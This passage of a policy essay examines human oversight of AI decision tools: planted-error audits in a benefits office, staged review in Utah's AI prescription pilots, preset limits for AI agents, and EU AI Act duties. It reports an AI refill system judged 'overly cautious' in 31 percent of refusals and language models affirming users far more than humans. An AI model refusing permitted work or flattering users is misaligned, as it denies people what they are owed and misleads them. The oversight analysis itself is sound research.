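But testing requires people who know how to design and interpret studies, and the results may not carry over from one setting to another. Nobody has settled whether an organisation should repeat the test after each software update or change of staff. For some goals, such as fairness, there may be no agreed right answer to test against. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by testing where a checklist gives no clear result. They have not tried either method, and they worry that the uncertainty will most burden small businesses that cannot afford a compliance department.

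The county could run a modest version by giving each caseworker one planted file a day, made from an old claim with a known outcome. This would take up one of her 17 daily checks, so she would miss about nine more real errors a year. After 20 working days, she might have found 12 of her 20 planted errors. That result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 36 to 81 percent, so it would be unfair to judge her by it. Together, the six caseworkers would have seen 120 planted errors, enough to estimate the office's detection rate to within about nine percentage points.

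Some of the planted files should have correct flags. Otherwise a caseworker could score perfectly by dismissing every flag, and the office would not learn how many correct ones she dismisses. The planted errors also have to resemble the ones that do harm. Staff who spot every mistyped account number may still miss the cleaner's second job, and an office that doesn't know about the problem with wages won't think to test for it.

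Random audits of finished cases can reveal errors that nobody anticipated. But the EDPS points out that they come after the decision. They don't help people outside the sample, and a small group can suffer many errors before enough of its members are sampled to reveal the pattern. The EDPS therefore recommends samples that cover different groups, and a procedure for passing the findings on to those who maintain the system and train the staff.

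### Loosening review in stages

Close review is most useful when nobody yet knows how a system behaves, so an organisation can start by checking everything and check less as evidence comes in. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year trial in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can select only from preapproved treatments, offers no oral medication and does not cover severe acne.

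For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before it is issued. In the next stage, for up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews each one afterwards. After that, physicians review only a sample. Sources differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly reviews of a sample in the third. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, relies on the company's announcement. In it, the company promises two physicians working independently in the first stage, reviews at least once a week in the second, and monthly reviews in the third of a 10 percent sample and every case that involves a side effect or an escalation.

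The announcement also sets conditions for moving on. Physicians must agree with at least 95 percent of the prescriptions, no patient may have a serious adverse event, and the state must approve in writing. The agreement target is fairly demanding, because a system with a long-run agreement rate of 90 percent would have only about a 6 percent chance of reaching 95 out of 100. Meeting the safety target is weaker evidence, because 100 patients without a serious event are still compatible with a rate of up to 3 percent. Agreement also means little if physicians approve prescriptions without much thought, so it would be most informative if they chose a treatment before seeing the system's choice.

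An earlier Utah pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, shows that whether a system meets its target can depend on how approvals are counted. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that during the first five months, physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the system recommended. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case, and in 97 percent of cases at least one of them approved. The system would therefore meet a 95 percent target only if the second physician's approvals counted. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, though the state has since begun an independent review.

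Physicians also judged the system "overly cautious" in 31 percent of the cases it declined to renew, and Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more. That might well help patients, but the reviews so far cover the system before that change, so a careful regulator would probably make Doctronic repeat at least part of the first stage.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy must set up such a trial jointly with the agency that regulates the industry, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. In April the state's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, which it had learned about only after the system was live. Board members helped develop the acne pilot, and Nolla must send the state monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

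A benefits office could adopt stages without a regulator, but it should be slower to reach the last one because a claimant whose money stops may go without, whereas an acne patient with a rash can message a physician through the app. The office also needs a rule for going back, such as returning to full review whenever a monthly sample of 50 files contains six or more errors. If checks find every error, this would happen by chance in about one month in 26 at the usual error rate of 5 percent, and in nearly four months in five if the rate rose to 15 percent. Checking the sample would take about 21 hours a month. Someone with statistical training has to choose the sample size and the error threshold, but anyone can then apply the rule.

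### Setting limits before an agent acts

Sampling finished cases works for prescriptions and benefit claims because each one is a separate decision. An AI agent may take hundreds of small steps on one task, and a person who has to approve each of them soon stops reading them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving much of the overseer's work to before and after the agent acts.

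Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Approving every reply would save her little work over writing them herself, but occasionally checking overall patterns could miss a breach of confidence. She therefore sets out in advance what the agent may do, what it must never do, which values it should respect, and when it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she reads its logs and its reasons for its actions, and revises the rules. They call this anticipatory oversight and see it as a supplement to intervening while the agent works, since the rules determine when it must ask her.

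In the county office, an agent might be allowed to request missing payslips and send reminders, but not to stop a payment. It would have to pass a claim to a caseworker if two pay records conflicted or a claimant mentioned eviction. If these limits meant that 280 of the 300 requests in a session didn't need her review, the caseworker could spend three minutes on each of the other 20 and finish in an hour. Spending even half a minute on every request would take her two and a half hours.

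Writing good limits for an AI agent is harder than briefing a new colleague. Baum and colleagues point out that human subordinates learn an organisation's purposes through training and conversation, and a manager can ask whether they understand why something matters. None of this is reliable with an agent, so the overseer has to write down much of what she would normally leave unsaid.

Baum and colleagues write that the arrangement can fail in specification, translation, compliance or inspection. The office might forget to mention people with two jobs, or its rule about vulnerable claimants might become a search for the word "vulnerable". The agent might break a rule, or nobody might read the logs. Limits enforced by software protect against disobedience better than written instructions do, because an agent without access to the payment system cannot stop a payment, even if it misreads its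 orders. The proposal is philosophical and includes no experiments measuring how many harmful actions such limits prevent. An office of six would probably need the developer to build the limits, though its caseworkers know best which actions can cause claimants serious hardship.

The office could also have a second automated system check the first, which would take almost no staff time. If the first makes 100 errors and the second catches 80 percent of each kind, 20 remain. The check is less effective when both systems make the same mistakes. If both treat uneven wages as a sign of fraud, perhaps because they were trained on similar data, the second will usually confirm the first's mistakes about wages. If 40 of the 100 errors are of this kind and the second catches only 10 percent of them, while still catching 80 percent of the rest, 48 errors remain, and 36 of them affect people like the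 cleaner.

A caseworker may also find two systems that agree more persuasive than one, even when their agreement adds little evidence. A better second check uses different information or a different method. For example, a simple program that averages the cleaner's wages over four weeks, as the benefit rules require, would catch the mistake about her claim because it doesn't estimate suspicion. The office can test any automated checker with the same planted errors it gives its staff, but it will probably need outside help to find out whether two products share a model or training data.

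### People around the reviewer

Some errors are hard for one caseworker to see, however carefully she works. The county's tool flags about 100 claims a year from people with two employers. Each of the six caseworkers receives about 17 of these claims, fewer than two a month, and may never notice that almost all the flags are mistaken. A half-hour meeting once a month to compare overrides would take 36 hours of staff time a year. Fully checking the 92 mistaken flags takes 38 hours, so the meetings would save about as much time as they take if they led the office to fix the problem.

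Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends on such relationships among people at least as much as on the relationship between one person and a machine. She thinks professionals build expertise by working and disagreeing with each other, and that they may consult colleagues less once a system offers a confident answer. She cites a finding that leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49 percent more often than humans did. A caseworker who asks a chatbot whether she is right to stop a payment may therefore hear less disagreement than she would from a colleague. Banks also wants professionals to work with developers, for instance by helping to correct data. Her essay is theoretical and offers no measurements, but it fits the team discussions in Douglas County, where teams did resist the scores.

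The EDPS recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions, either to check the first person's conclusion or to judge the case without knowing that conclusion. An overloaded office should use second reviews sparingly. If two caseworkers each independently find 80 percent of errors, together they find 96 percent, but they get through only half as many files. If files are chosen at random, the office would catch about 0.4 errors a day per caseworker instead of 0.7. Second reviews make more sense for the few decisions that would be hardest to reverse.

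Someone with more authority than a caseworker should handle recurring errors. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the example of a system that regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need. They argue that senior staff should have the system corrected rather than expect frontline workers to adjust every case. They also want senior staff to investigate sudden drops in overrides and to have access to technical experts independent of the vendor. A small county would struggle to employ such experts, but several counties might share a team, or a state could provide one.

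Claimants and their advocates often have information that the office lacks. If software matches a claimant's file to a stranger's pay record, the claimant will recognise the mistake immediately. A legal aid lawyer who meets four cleaners with stopped payments in one month may see the pattern before any caseworker does. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend giving recipients formal powers, at least to obtain information from agencies and contractors. They think agencies should pay recipients for taking part in oversight without counting the money against their benefits, and they doubt that a standard 30-day comment period is enough to examine a system that took years to build. Their advice draws on a workshop and earlier research, so there is little evidence yet of how many errors such participation would catch.

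The simplest version is to write to the cleaner before her money stops, telling her what looks wrong and asking for an explanation. This requires no technical skill, although someone has to read the replies. People who don't answer may be ill, afraid or unable to read the letter, so the office shouldn't treat silence as an admission. The Robodebt scheme also asked people to explain discrepancies, but it treated those who didn't reply as owing money.

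### What a small office can do by itself

An office with six caseworkers and no technical staff could limit its flags, write to claimants before stopping payments, hold the monthly meeting and plant old claims among the new ones. Its caseworkers already know the benefit rules well enough to do this. The office would probably need help to rank files by their chance of error, design a sound audit sample, redesign the screen, restrict an agent's permissions or compare two automated systems. Most of the measures that require help could save a lot of staff time, so the offices that most need them may be the least able to introduce them.

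The measures also use the same staff hours. Of her 17 daily checks, the caseworker might use 13 on the files most likely to be wrong, three on random files and one on a planted file. She would catch about 1.2 real errors a day, compared with 0.7 if she chose all 17 at random, and the office would learn where its tool fails and how often its staff notice errors. But she would still miss 1.8 errors a day unless the office reduced the number of flags or found more people to check them.

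## How existing law divides oversight duties

Data protection law covers what a reviewer did in a particular case. The EU's AI Act also covers what happens before she opens a file, and gives separate duties to the developer, which it calls the provider, and to the deployer. The Act bans some uses of AI, but most of its duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that affect people's access to jobs, education and essential services. If the county benefits office were in the EU, its tool would almost certainly be high-risk. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

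### Following one warning through the Act

The caseworker who opens the cleaner's file needs to know that the tool handles uneven wages badly. Several articles of the Act affect whether she finds out and whether she can act on it.

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to test the system before selling it. They must remove or reduce these risks through design as far as is technically feasible. For the risks that remain, they must give deployers information and, "where appropriate", training. They must also consider the knowledge and experience they can expect of the deployer, and the context in which it will presumably use the system. A provider that sells to offices with six caseworkers should therefore write instructions that people without statistical training can understand.

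The presumable context of a benefits office arguably includes a heavy caseload. Providers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines this as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. If the tool is meant to help staff choose which files to read, a caseworker who stops payments without reading the files is misusing it in a way the provider could easily foresee. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The provider could build a daily limit on flags into the software, but it can't hire another caseworker for the office.

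The provider's warning about wages belongs in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these instructions to state how accurate the system is, by what measure, and which known or foreseeable circumstances could affect its accuracy. The provider has to report results for particular groups, such as people with two employers, only "when appropriate". Even a conscientious provider might not know that only 8 percent of the county's flags on these people are right, because that figure depends partly on how common wrong claims are in the county.

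The instructions must also list the computing and hardware resources the system needs and how often it needs maintenance. Article 13 does not mention staff, so a provider does not have to tell the office that a proper check takes a caseworker 25 minutes. The provider may add this, because the list is only a minimum.

The European Commission's *Article 14* generally requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the wage problem, the provider could redesign the screen to show both sets of payslips side by side before the score, or write an instruction to compare them before stopping a payment. A redesign costs the provider money. An instruction costs it almost nothing but takes up the caseworker's time on every such file. Article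 9 favours design where it is technically feasible, which should discourage providers from leaving everything to the instructions.

Whichever route the provider takes, it must supply the system so that overseers can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. These requirements cover much of the knowledge and the power to intervene that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight, but they don't cover exhaustion or managers who punish overrides.

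Being aware of automation bias may not protect people from it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), which models legal penalties for ineffective oversight, cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance. According to the paper, Article 14 anticipates this failure but cannot prevent it. The percentage alone does not show how often the clinicians were wrong or whether a warning would have helped them.

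The European Commission's *Article 26* contains most of the office's own duties. The office must take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure it uses the tool according to the instructions. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to believe the tool may endanger people's rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. An office might therefore break the law if it learned that nearly all the tool's flags on people with two jobs were wrong but just kept dismissing them one at a time.

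Public bodies must also put their oversight plans in writing. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires them to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. The assessment describes how and how often the public body will use the system, whom the system could harm, and how the body will carry out human oversight according to the instructions. The body then sends the results to the national authority that enforces the Act.

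An official there who read that each caseworker receives 60 files a day, and that a full check takes 25 minutes, could see that the plan would not work. But Article 27 does not require the office to state staff hours. The office also only has to notify the authority, whereas Green's institutional oversight would require it to get approval. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, also point out that many high-risk uses do not require an assessment, including private employers' use of AI to manage staff.

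### Time and staffing

None of these articles sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. Only Article 14(5) specifies a number of overseers, and it applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the rule disproportionate.

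An argument that seven minutes per file is unlawful would have to rely on more general wording. Article 26 requires "necessary support" for overseers, and it would be strange if that did not include enough time to open the file. Article 14's requirement of effective oversight is less useful against the office because it concerns the provider's design. The provider may have complied by supplying a tool that a caseworker with 25 minutes per file could oversee.

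The office would probably reply that Article 26(3) preserves its freedom to organise its own resources. But the article preserves that freedom for the purpose of implementing the provider's oversight measures. This seems to let the office decide whether two caseworkers or all six check the flags, though it is a weak basis for giving none of them enough time. No court has yet applied these duties, so both arguments remain open.

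Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden, groups Article 14's requirements under the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. Lack of time fits most naturally under environment. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises Fink's chapter on the article and a podcast about her research. It reports her concern that civil servants may be formally accountable for decisions they lack the time or understanding to influence, which she calls setting the human up for failure.

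Fink also thinks people are not very good at checking an algorithm's output for accuracy and are better suited to hearing from those affected. The evidence on accuracy is more mixed, since Allegheny County's screeners caught many faulty scores when they could read the underlying records. But her advice to give people tasks they can do well would suit the county office. The cleaner could explain her two jobs in a five-minute phone call, which would be much quicker than working them out from payslips.

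In *Exploring article 14 of the EU AI proposal*, Constantino (2022) tested the Commission's original proposal against conditions in police departments and other street-level bureaucracies. Constantino argued that Article 14 put little emphasis on overseers' own responsibilities, might not succeed in such organisations, and could harm fundamental rights. The adopted Act addresses part of this problem by requiring competent, trained overseers with authority. It does not address the conflicting goals and shortage of resources that Lipsky described, so a well-trained police officer with full authority may still have too many cases.

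### The weaker duty to train staff

One rule about overseers' knowledge already applies. Article 4 of the Act concerns AI literacy, the skills and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way. Unlike the articles on oversight, it covers all AI systems, including ordinary chatbots. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty in July. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The regulation explains that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and especially burdened smaller ones. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the new duty an "obligation of means". The office has to make an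 effort, but it doesn't break the rule just because a caseworker still thinks that a score of 90 means a 90 percent chance of fraud.

Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, similarly says in *AI literacy* that Article 4 applies to organisations of every size but does not require standardised courses, certificates or an AI officer. It warns that poor AI literacy could still breach an organisation's duty of care, especially if someone comes to harm, and recommends that organisations keep records of what they have done.

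The amendment did not change Article 26. Once that article applies in December 2027, the office will need overseers with the competence and training that the tool requires, even if it has already satisfied Article 4. Until then, only the weaker of the two duties, Article 4, is in force. A general course on AI might satisfy that duty but would not teach caseworkers about the problem with wages.

### Must deployers carry out the provider's measures?

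Gardhouse and colleagues write that providers must design systems for oversight and tell deployers how to carry it out, but that deployers do not have to implement the oversight measures. In their view, the deployer's general duty to follow the instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. They also think the duty to monitor a system requires only passive observation, and suspension if serious risks arise. The only explicit oversight duty they find for deployers is to assign competent people.

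The claim is hard to reconcile with the text. Article 26(1) requires deployers to take measures to ensure that they follow the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires those instructions to include the oversight measures, so deployers seem obliged to carry the measures out. Article 26(3) supports this reading, since it refers to deployers "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". So does Article 27, which requires public bodies to describe how they will implement the measures. Gardhouse and colleagues cite Article 13(1), which is about design, rather than Article 26(1) as the source of the duty to follow instructions.

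Baum and colleagues read the Act almost the opposite way. They suggest that Article 26 could require deployers to set an AI agent's limits in advance and inspect its logs afterwards. They insist that this work should not depend on the deployer's goodwill. In their view, providers would have a matching duty under Article 14 to design agents that deployers can oversee in this way.

Gardhouse and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that the duty may amount to little in practice. Suppose the instructions require caseworkers to compare all payslips before stopping a payment because of uneven wages, and 20 of a caseworker's 60 daily files need this check. At 25 minutes each, the checks would take 500 minutes, which is longer than her 420-minute working day. On the stricter reading of Article 26, the office must reduce the number of flags, find more staff, or leave the payments running.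 If Gardhouse and colleagues are right, the office might only have to give the files to a competent caseworker and let her do what she can.

But if the instructions said only that a qualified employee should review each flag, the two readings would hardly differ. The office could follow that instruction in seven minutes per file, or perhaps in one. How much a deployer must do depends heavily on what the provider writes, and a provider has a commercial reason to ask for little. A tool that needs 25 minutes of checking per flag looks more expensive than a competitor's tool with vaguer instructions. Article 14 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the risks, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that providers usually assess their own compliance before selling a system, and that the Act requires outside assessment only in limited circumstances.

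Practising lawyers have also found the Act unclear on this subject. The legal newsletter article *Human oversight of AI systems*, from In Principle, says the Act clearly calls for human oversight in general but is less clear about what organisations using AI must do. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's requirements into questions about hiring tools. These include whether the developer, the recruiter or someone else is responsible for oversight, and whether the provider and deployer have a way to keep improving the measures as new risks emerge. If the provider and deployer can't answer these questions, each may assume that the other is handling oversight.

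An organisation that builds a tool for its own use can't pass oversight duties to anyone else. If New Zealand's ACC were an EU agency and its claims model counted as high-risk, it would be both provider and deployer. It would have to find the model's weaknesses, write the instructions for using it and follow them.

### Tools built on another company's model

Many providers build their systems on a general-purpose model from another company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. If a benefits tool used a language model to summarise claimants' letters, its provider would have to explain the tool's limitations to the county, although the provider might know little about why the model leaves things out.

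The amended Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's separate disclosure rules for model developers are not detailed enough for providers to support close oversight of AI agents. A written agreement might fill the gap, but a small software company may find it hard to get good terms from a much larger supplier.

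Agents also make some of the abilities in Article 14 harder to provide. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that an automatic shutdown works only if someone can specify in advance what should trigger it, and that undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to. If an agent has told the cleaner's landlord that her benefit has stopped, restoring the payment does not undo the message. They also warn that effective oversight can be so burdensome that it removes the main reason for using an agent, which is that it works by itself.

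### Postponed rules and an unfinished standard

The duties in Articles 9, 13, 14, 26 and 27 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which took effect six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and benefits. For AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, including some medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

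The European Union said it delayed the rules mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission had wanted the rules to start once it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, or at a final deadline if that came first. The Council and Parliament chose fixed dates instead. This lets providers and deployers plan ahead, but the duties could begin before the details of how to comply are settled.

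The standard for human oversight is EN 18229-1, which also covers logging and transparency. In *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (February 2026), VDE described it as forthcoming and expected it to turn the legal duties into engineering and governance methods. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that early in the year it was still a confidential working draft that had not reached public consultation. The European standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of 2026 and had decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a successful consultation vote.

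Even a finished standard may not specify how much time a review needs. Gardhouse and colleagues write that the standard on accuracy includes measures and methods but not how accurate a system must be before it can be sold. If the oversight standard follows the same approach, it might describe how providers can test whether people notice errors without specifying how many they must notice. Most members of the committee writing these standards come from industry. Universities and civil society groups are allowed to take part but often lack the resources, so people like the cleaner are likely to have little influence on what counts as effective oversight.

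The Digital Omnibus also makes the Commission responsible for having guidance and other support ready "in due time", but sets no date for guidance on oversight. The Commission's AI Office must produce a template for the impact assessments under Article 27. The template could include a field for the number of staff hours a deployer has set aside for reviews, although the article does not require that figure.

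Some systems will be exempt from the new requirements for longer. If a company lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring tool to a private employer in November 2027, it can keep selling that model without meeting the requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This gives providers a reason to release systems before the deadline, and perhaps to put off redesigning a screen that makes errors hard to see.

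*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* concludes that until late 2027, contracts will determine whether human oversight is real, if anything does. This slightly overstates the case, because the data protection rules on automated decisions and the weakened Article 4 already apply. But neither requires a provider to tell the county how its tool performs for people with two employers. A buyer who wants that figure in 2026 has to ask for it before signing, so someone at the office has to know that it matters.

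### Other ways to divide the work

The AI Act mainly divides oversight between the provider and the deployer. California's privacy regulations and Britain's data protection law focus on the organisation that makes the decision. Both regimes generally don't require that organisation to have a qualified reviewer if it gives the people affected other protections, such as an opt-out or a right to contest the decision. Under the AI Act, the deployer of a high-risk system has to tell people that it is using the system, but this notice can't replace oversight.

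The reviewer also gets less help from the developer under the Californian and British approach. Under California's rules and Britain's draft guidance, she is expected to understand the system's output, but neither by itself obliges the developer to explain it to her, whereas the AI Act does impose that duty, at least on paper.

Utah's acne pilot gives most of the oversight work to Nolla Health, the company that supplies the system. Nolla also arranges for physicians to review the prescriptions, so it can't blame a customer for having too few reviewers. Its plan includes specific figures that the AI Act lacks, such as the 95 percent agreement target. Utah can require such figures because it approves each pilot individually. A single figure would be much harder to write into a law that covers hiring, border control and benefits.

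## Who should bear which duties

Existing laws divide oversight duties in different ways. Several parties could have prevented the mistake about the cleaner's pay. The developer could have made the tool average her wages over four weeks. The county could have given its caseworker fewer files. Whoever approved the purchase could have asked how often the tool is right when it flags someone with two employers. The four main positions differ on which of them should have had to act, and none puts the duty mainly on the caseworker, although her name is on the decision.

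### Blaming the person who signed

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though she had little control over it. The person protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the impact of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant where part of a reactor core melted in March 1979. Operators had shut off emergency pumps because they thought the system had too much water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room did not show the water level directly, so the operators had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full. Managers had also put up with a clogging filter for weeks.

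In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. According to Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide.

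Elish accepts that operators make real mistakes, and she writes about public blame rather than legal liability. Operators do not always get the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish thinks this was partly because months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault before the accidents became public.

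Public agencies can shift blame in the same way. Green describes how Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Elish and Htin also use the term "liability sponge" for people in this position. Htin points out that a child-welfare worker may be blamed for ignoring the data if she overrides the score and a child dies, or for enforcing bias if she follows a biased score.

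Fining such a worker could easily make her decisions worse. The county's caseworker would dismiss a flag only if she thought it at least 82 percent likely to be wrong, because her manager punishes her for dismissing correct ones. Suppose a new fine for letting wrong flags stand raised her cost for that mistake from $60 to $360. If dismissing a correct flag still cost her $240 in trouble, and the paperwork for any dismissal still cost $6 of her time, her threshold would fall to 41 percent (246 ÷ 600). About 74 percent of the tool's flags are wrong, so on self-interest alone she would dismiss every flag without reading the file, including the correct ones. A fine for dismissing correct flags would make her defer to the tool more, and neither fine would give her time to read the payslips.

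Green would still hold overseers accountable, but less so if the agency should not have been using the algorithm at all, or if no one could reasonably have expected them to oversee it. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, is more open to penalties and suggests considering liability for overseers who fail intentionally or negligently, as doctors already face. The two views are compatible. A caseworker who has an hour for each file, knows the tool's weaknesses and still signs without looking deserves a penalty, but one with seven minutes usually does not.

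### The case for deployers

If duties belong with whoever controls the working conditions, knows the setting and gains from the system, the deployer should bear them. As the deployer, the county controls most of what limits the caseworker, including how many flags she receives and what happens to her when she dismisses a correct one. It also knows its own claimants and benefit rules better than a distant software company does. Since the county keeps the savings from the tool, it should pay for the checking that makes the tool safe to use.

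The trouble is that many deployers cannot judge the system. Even in large organisations, most of the people McCormack and colleagues interviewed complained of having to trust other companies blindly. In some cases no deployer could do the job. Htin gives the example of a hospital tool that finds tumours from patterns too subtle for a doctor to see. American courts often call someone negligent if

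B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. If no amount of effort would let the doctor verify the output, B is practically infinite and the hospital was not negligent. A law that placed the whole duty on the hospital could then leave an injured patient with no negligence claim against anyone.

A defender of this position could reply that no office has to buy a tool it doesn't understand. It can hire an expert, share one with neighbouring offices, or demand better information before buying. Excusing ignorance would also reward buyers for asking fewer questions.

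This reply works for a large hospital group, but a county with six caseworkers will probably have to accept the developer's standard contract. *Humans Outside the Loop* argues that contractual limits on liability distance the companies that create AI products from the harm they cause and make it harder to trace where the problem began. The county would have a duty to know about the wage problem, but the only company able to explain it would have little reason to.

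### The case for developers

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that liability should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Htin thinks this party is often the developer, because it costs less for the developer to make a system easier to understand once than for every customer to struggle to oversee it.

Because of the wage problem, the county spends about 38 hours a year, or $1,380 of staff time, fully checking 92 mistaken flags on people with two employers. If 200 similar offices use the tool, together they spend $276,000 a year on those checks. Suppose the developer could fix the fault for $50,000. No single office would pay that much to save 38 hours a year, but the fix would save all 200 offices the work. The developer has little reason to make it as long as its customers bear the cost of the checks.

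Under a related rule, safety engineers first try to remove a hazard by design, then to guard against it, and only then to warn people about it. A warning works only if someone notices it, remembers it and has time to act on it, every time, so an overloaded office is an especially poor place to rely on warnings. Correcting how the tool treats wages would protect the cleaner even when staff are too rushed to heed a warning.

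Htin proposes that when a system causes harm nobody can explain, the developer should be presumed negligent unless it shows that it followed a recognised standard for managing risk. This would help claimants who cannot inspect the software. But a developer could follow every step of a general standard without testing whether a caseworker notices an error about wages, so the standard would have to include such tests.

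The developer does not set caseloads, however good its software is. Htin concedes that developers cannot monitor countless deployments or foresee every kind of harm. If the developer had to pay for every error that caseworkers missed, the county would have even less reason to limit caseloads, and the developer might stop selling to offices it considered badly run.

Supporters of this position can partly answer the objection. A developer can know that benefits offices are busy without visiting the county. It could limit the number of flags to fit the hours available for checking them, and warn managers when reviews become implausibly short. But the limit works only if the office reports its hours honestly, and many people would object to a software company timing its customers' employees. Developers can therefore reasonably be required to design for foreseeable overload, but somebody else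 has to provide the staff.

Some systems keep learning or changing after they are sold. Laux argues that their developers should take on some oversight duties, case by case, if the changes would otherwise make the deployer's oversight largely ineffective.

### Making each duty depend on the other

The developer can find out how long a proper check takes and what skills it requires, while the deployer knows how much time and skill its staff have. Without both facts, nobody can tell in advance whether the oversight will work. On the conditional view, the developer should therefore have to prove what a proper check requires, and the deployer should have to prove that its staff have the time and skill to do it, before anyone uses the system.

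The developer would recruit people similar to its customers' staff and give them files with known errors. It would publish how many errors they found, how long they took and what training they had. The deployer would multiply the time per file by the number of files it expected and show that it had enough trained people to check them. If it didn't, it would have to reduce the number of flags, find more staff or do without the tool. The county could not show this, because each caseworker would need 1,500 minutes a day for checking and has only 420.

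Publishing the checking time would let deployers compare what tools cost to run. A tool that needed ten minutes per flag would be cheaper to run than one that needed 25, so developers would have a reason to make errors easy to spot. They would also have a reason to understate the time, so either someone independent would have to repeat the tests or developers would have to be liable for wrong figures.

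For a widely sold product, the cost of testing might be small per customer. If 30 caseworkers each checked 40 files at 25 minutes per file, the test would take 500 hours and cost $18,000 in wages. Divided among 200 offices, that is $90 each, plus a share of the cost of designing and analysing the test. But a system built for one county would have only one customer to pay for the test.

Small offices might also lose access to useful tools that larger ones could afford to oversee. This loss matters if the tool would have helped people even with poor oversight. It matters less when the law allows the tool only because someone will oversee it, since a small office that can't do so lacks the safeguard that justified the permission. Several offices could share trained reviewers, or a developer could sell a version that flags fewer cases.

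Paper compliance is harder to deal with. The county could list six trained caseworkers and leave out the rest of their workload. On a February 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, Laux imagined an organisation that gives an overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors, then ticks a box saying it has instructed her. Only a test would show whether the instructions work.

*The oversight paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026) warns that overseers can lose skills they no longer practise, so a caseworker who passes even an honest test might later fail it. The conditional rule therefore needs repeated tests, for example with planted errors, and a duty to stop using the tool if the results become too poor.

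### What a promise to pay can prove

An organisation could also back its claims about oversight by promising to pay for failures. In September 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* analysed when such a promise would be believable. In its model, a firm sells expert work produced with AI, such as reading medical scans, and says its staff can still step in when the AI fails. Clients cannot see whether that is true. But a firm whose staff can catch errors will seldom have to pay for failures, so it can afford to promise a large payment that a firm without such staff could not.

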